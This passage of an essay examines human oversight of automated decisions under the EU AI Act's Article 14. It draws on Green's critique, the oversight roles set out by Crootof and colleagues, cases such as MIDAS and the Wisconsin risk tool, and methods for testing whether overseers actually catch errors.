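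Victims now depend mainly on national law. The EU has updated its rules on defective products to include software, but they cover harm such as injury and property damage. They wouldn't help someone whose bank had wrongly refused them a loan.

### Green's critique

Green thinks rules like these are a mistake, at least for governments. He reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict only fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and others require meaningful oversight.

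He finds two flaws in them. First, people can't reliably do what the policies ask. They follow bad advice, overrule good advice, and may add biases of their own. Second, requiring oversight that doesn't work makes a flawed system look safe, so agencies adopt algorithms they ought to reject. Vendors and agencies can also blame the human when something goes wrong.

A case that Crootof and colleagues mention illustrates this second flaw. In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, calling it "merely one tool available to a court". The court also required warnings about the program's limitations. Researchers later tested such warnings in an experiment and found limited effects. Few people would let a computer pass sentence, but having a judge involved made the program acceptable without making it more accurate.

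Green would require an agency to justify why an algorithm is appropriate for a decision at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before using the algorithm. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only if it was approved.

Requiring evidence beforehand is a good idea. Amsterdam did something similar with Smart Check, which the city dropped when the trial went badly. Public approval is less certain to help, because a vote protects the people an algorithm affects only if enough voters care about them. Dutch politicians were under pressure to catch benefit fraud, so they might well have approved the childcare model if the tax authority had asked them.

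Green's claim about what people can do also needs qualifying, because some human review is better than none. Crootof and colleagues describe a Michigan system called MIDAS, which accused people of unemployment benefit fraud. It sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many people never checked, and if they didn't answer, it began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93% of its fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have been different to begin with, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the reviewers. They may have spared many people false accusations, but a process that is wrong 44% of the time shouldn't be used to accuse anyone of fraud, even with human review.

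### Different jobs for the person in the loop

Whether human oversight works also depends on what the person is there to do, and the law often doesn't say. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles:

| Role | Why the person is there |
|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix errors, allow for unusual circumstances and counter bias |
| Resilience | To take over or shut the system down when it fails |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for the decision |
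| Dignitary | To treat the affected person with respect |
| Accountability | To answer for the outcome |
| Stand-in | To show that somebody has done something about the risk |
| Friction | To slow the process down |
| Warm body | To keep a human job |
| Interface | To help people use the system |

These roles require different designs. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains a decision must know how the system reached it but doesn't need the power to change it. Someone who is there only to take the blame needs neither that knowledge nor that power, so this role can easily produce a moral crumple zone.

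A design that serves one role can therefore undermine another. Suppose a bank's credit score is more accurate than its loan officers. To keep errors low, the bank might let them overrule the score only rarely. But an applicant who explains that he missed payments while in hospital would then be talking to someone who can't do anything about it. If the bank instead lets officers overrule the score whenever they find an applicant convincing, he gets a real hearing, but the bank may make more mistakes overall and favour persuasive applicants.

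The bank could partly avoid this conflict by letting the officer correct the facts behind a score, such as the missed payments, and recalculate the score. That wouldn't resolve cases where applicants object to how the system weighs the facts.

People may also disguise one role as another. Crootof and colleagues find it unsurprising that the American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", since doctors value their jobs. They don't think protecting jobs is always wrong, but they want people to admit when that is their aim. If doctors say they are needed to catch errors, a hospital can test whether they do, and might find that better software would catch more.

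The AI Act has the same confusion about what human oversight is for. Crootof and colleagues read the draft as aiming both to correct errors and to protect dignity, and Article 14 of the final Act still combines health and safety with fundamental rights. A provider would find it much harder to measure whether a loan officer has protected someone's dignity than to count the tumours a doctor misses.

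### Testing the overseer's performance

One reply to Green is that the law could require proof that overseers do their job. Crootof and colleagues show that American regulators already apply research on human performance in some dangerous industries:

- **Railways:** designers of certain train control systems must allow for operators' limited memory and attention. Companies are also told to record their assumptions about how people will perform, so that they can later compare them with experience.
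- **Nuclear power:** after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, in which an instrument showed an open valve as closed, the regulator began requiring control rooms to reflect the latest research on human factors. Its current design guidelines run to 563 pages.
- **Medical devices:** makers of some devices have to test whether the intended users can use them effectively.

These rules treat the operator's limits as something to design around, much as Bainbridge recommended. The same approach could work for hiring software. Before selling it, a provider would have to show that ordinary recruiters with a normal workload notice when the shortlist is skewed. If they fail to notice, as in the University of Washington experiment, the provider would have to change the software or find another safeguard.

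This reply is consistent with much of what Green says, since he also wants evidence that oversight works, but it makes failure seem less inevitable. Crootof and colleagues caution, however, that their examples come from industries where failures can kill people and heavy regulation is easier to justify. It is also easier to test whether an operator can prevent a train crash than whether an official can protect a right.

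### The value of a hearing

The other reply is that accuracy isn't the only reason to want a person. Even if a program could predict reoffending better than a judge, a defendant might reasonably want to explain himself to someone who can understand him before going to prison. Crootof and colleagues report two versions of this argument. In the stronger version, letting a machine make a serious decision about someone treats them as an object, so a human's presence is valuable in itself. In the weaker one, the human matters for what she does, such as listening, considering circumstances or giving reasons.

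The weaker version is more convincing. A clerk who says "that's all the computer will let me do" is human, but it's hard to see how she makes the decision any more respectful. An official who can hear an objection and act on it, however, offers something that Green's evidence about error rates doesn't measure.

A hearing can also take place after a decision, only for those who ask. Article 22 lets people request human intervention after an automated decision, which gives officials more time for each request. If software decides 10,000 applications and 300 people object, two officials could spend an hour on each objection and finish in about four weeks. Spending an hour on each of the 10,000 applications would take them more than two years. However, people have to know that they can object, and those who most need a hearing may be the least likely to ask.

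This defence doesn't justify the whole of Article 14. A right to be heard is a good reason to keep a person involved in decisions about loans, benefits and prison sentences, but not to have someone double-check a scan if that makes the diagnosis worse.

### What would show that Article 14 works

Nobody can yet measure the article's effects, because it doesn't apply until December 2027. Companies will soon be able to show training certificates, stop buttons and signed approvals, but a company could have all of these and still have overseers who catch no errors.

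The most direct evidence would come from planting errors in the overseers' normal work and stopping them before they affected anyone. Natural errors are often too rare to give a precise estimate of the share that overseers catch. If a system is wrong in 1% of cases, an overseer who reviews 1,000 cases will see about ten errors. Catching five would be consistent with a true catch rate from about 24% to 76%. With 50 planted errors, catching half would narrow the range to about 37% to 63%.

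Testers would also have to count the correct outputs that overseers wrongly change, and compare the final decisions with those of the system alone. They would need results for each group of applicants or patients, since overseers might improve accuracy overall while reducing it for one group. They should repeat the test after several months, because overseers may become less alert over time.

None of this would show that the article made the difference, since a careful hospital might have trained its doctors anyway. To test this, researchers could compare similar deployers before and after the duties start, or randomly assign some overseers to the measures that a standard requires and others to the usual arrangement. The delay makes this easier, because researchers still have a year to record how well overseers do without the law.

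Hearings would require different evidence. Regulators could check how many people learn that they can object, how long they wait, and whether the official changes the decision when the objection is correct. They could also submit test complaints about known errors, such as a paid debt recorded as unpaid, and count how many the bank corrects.
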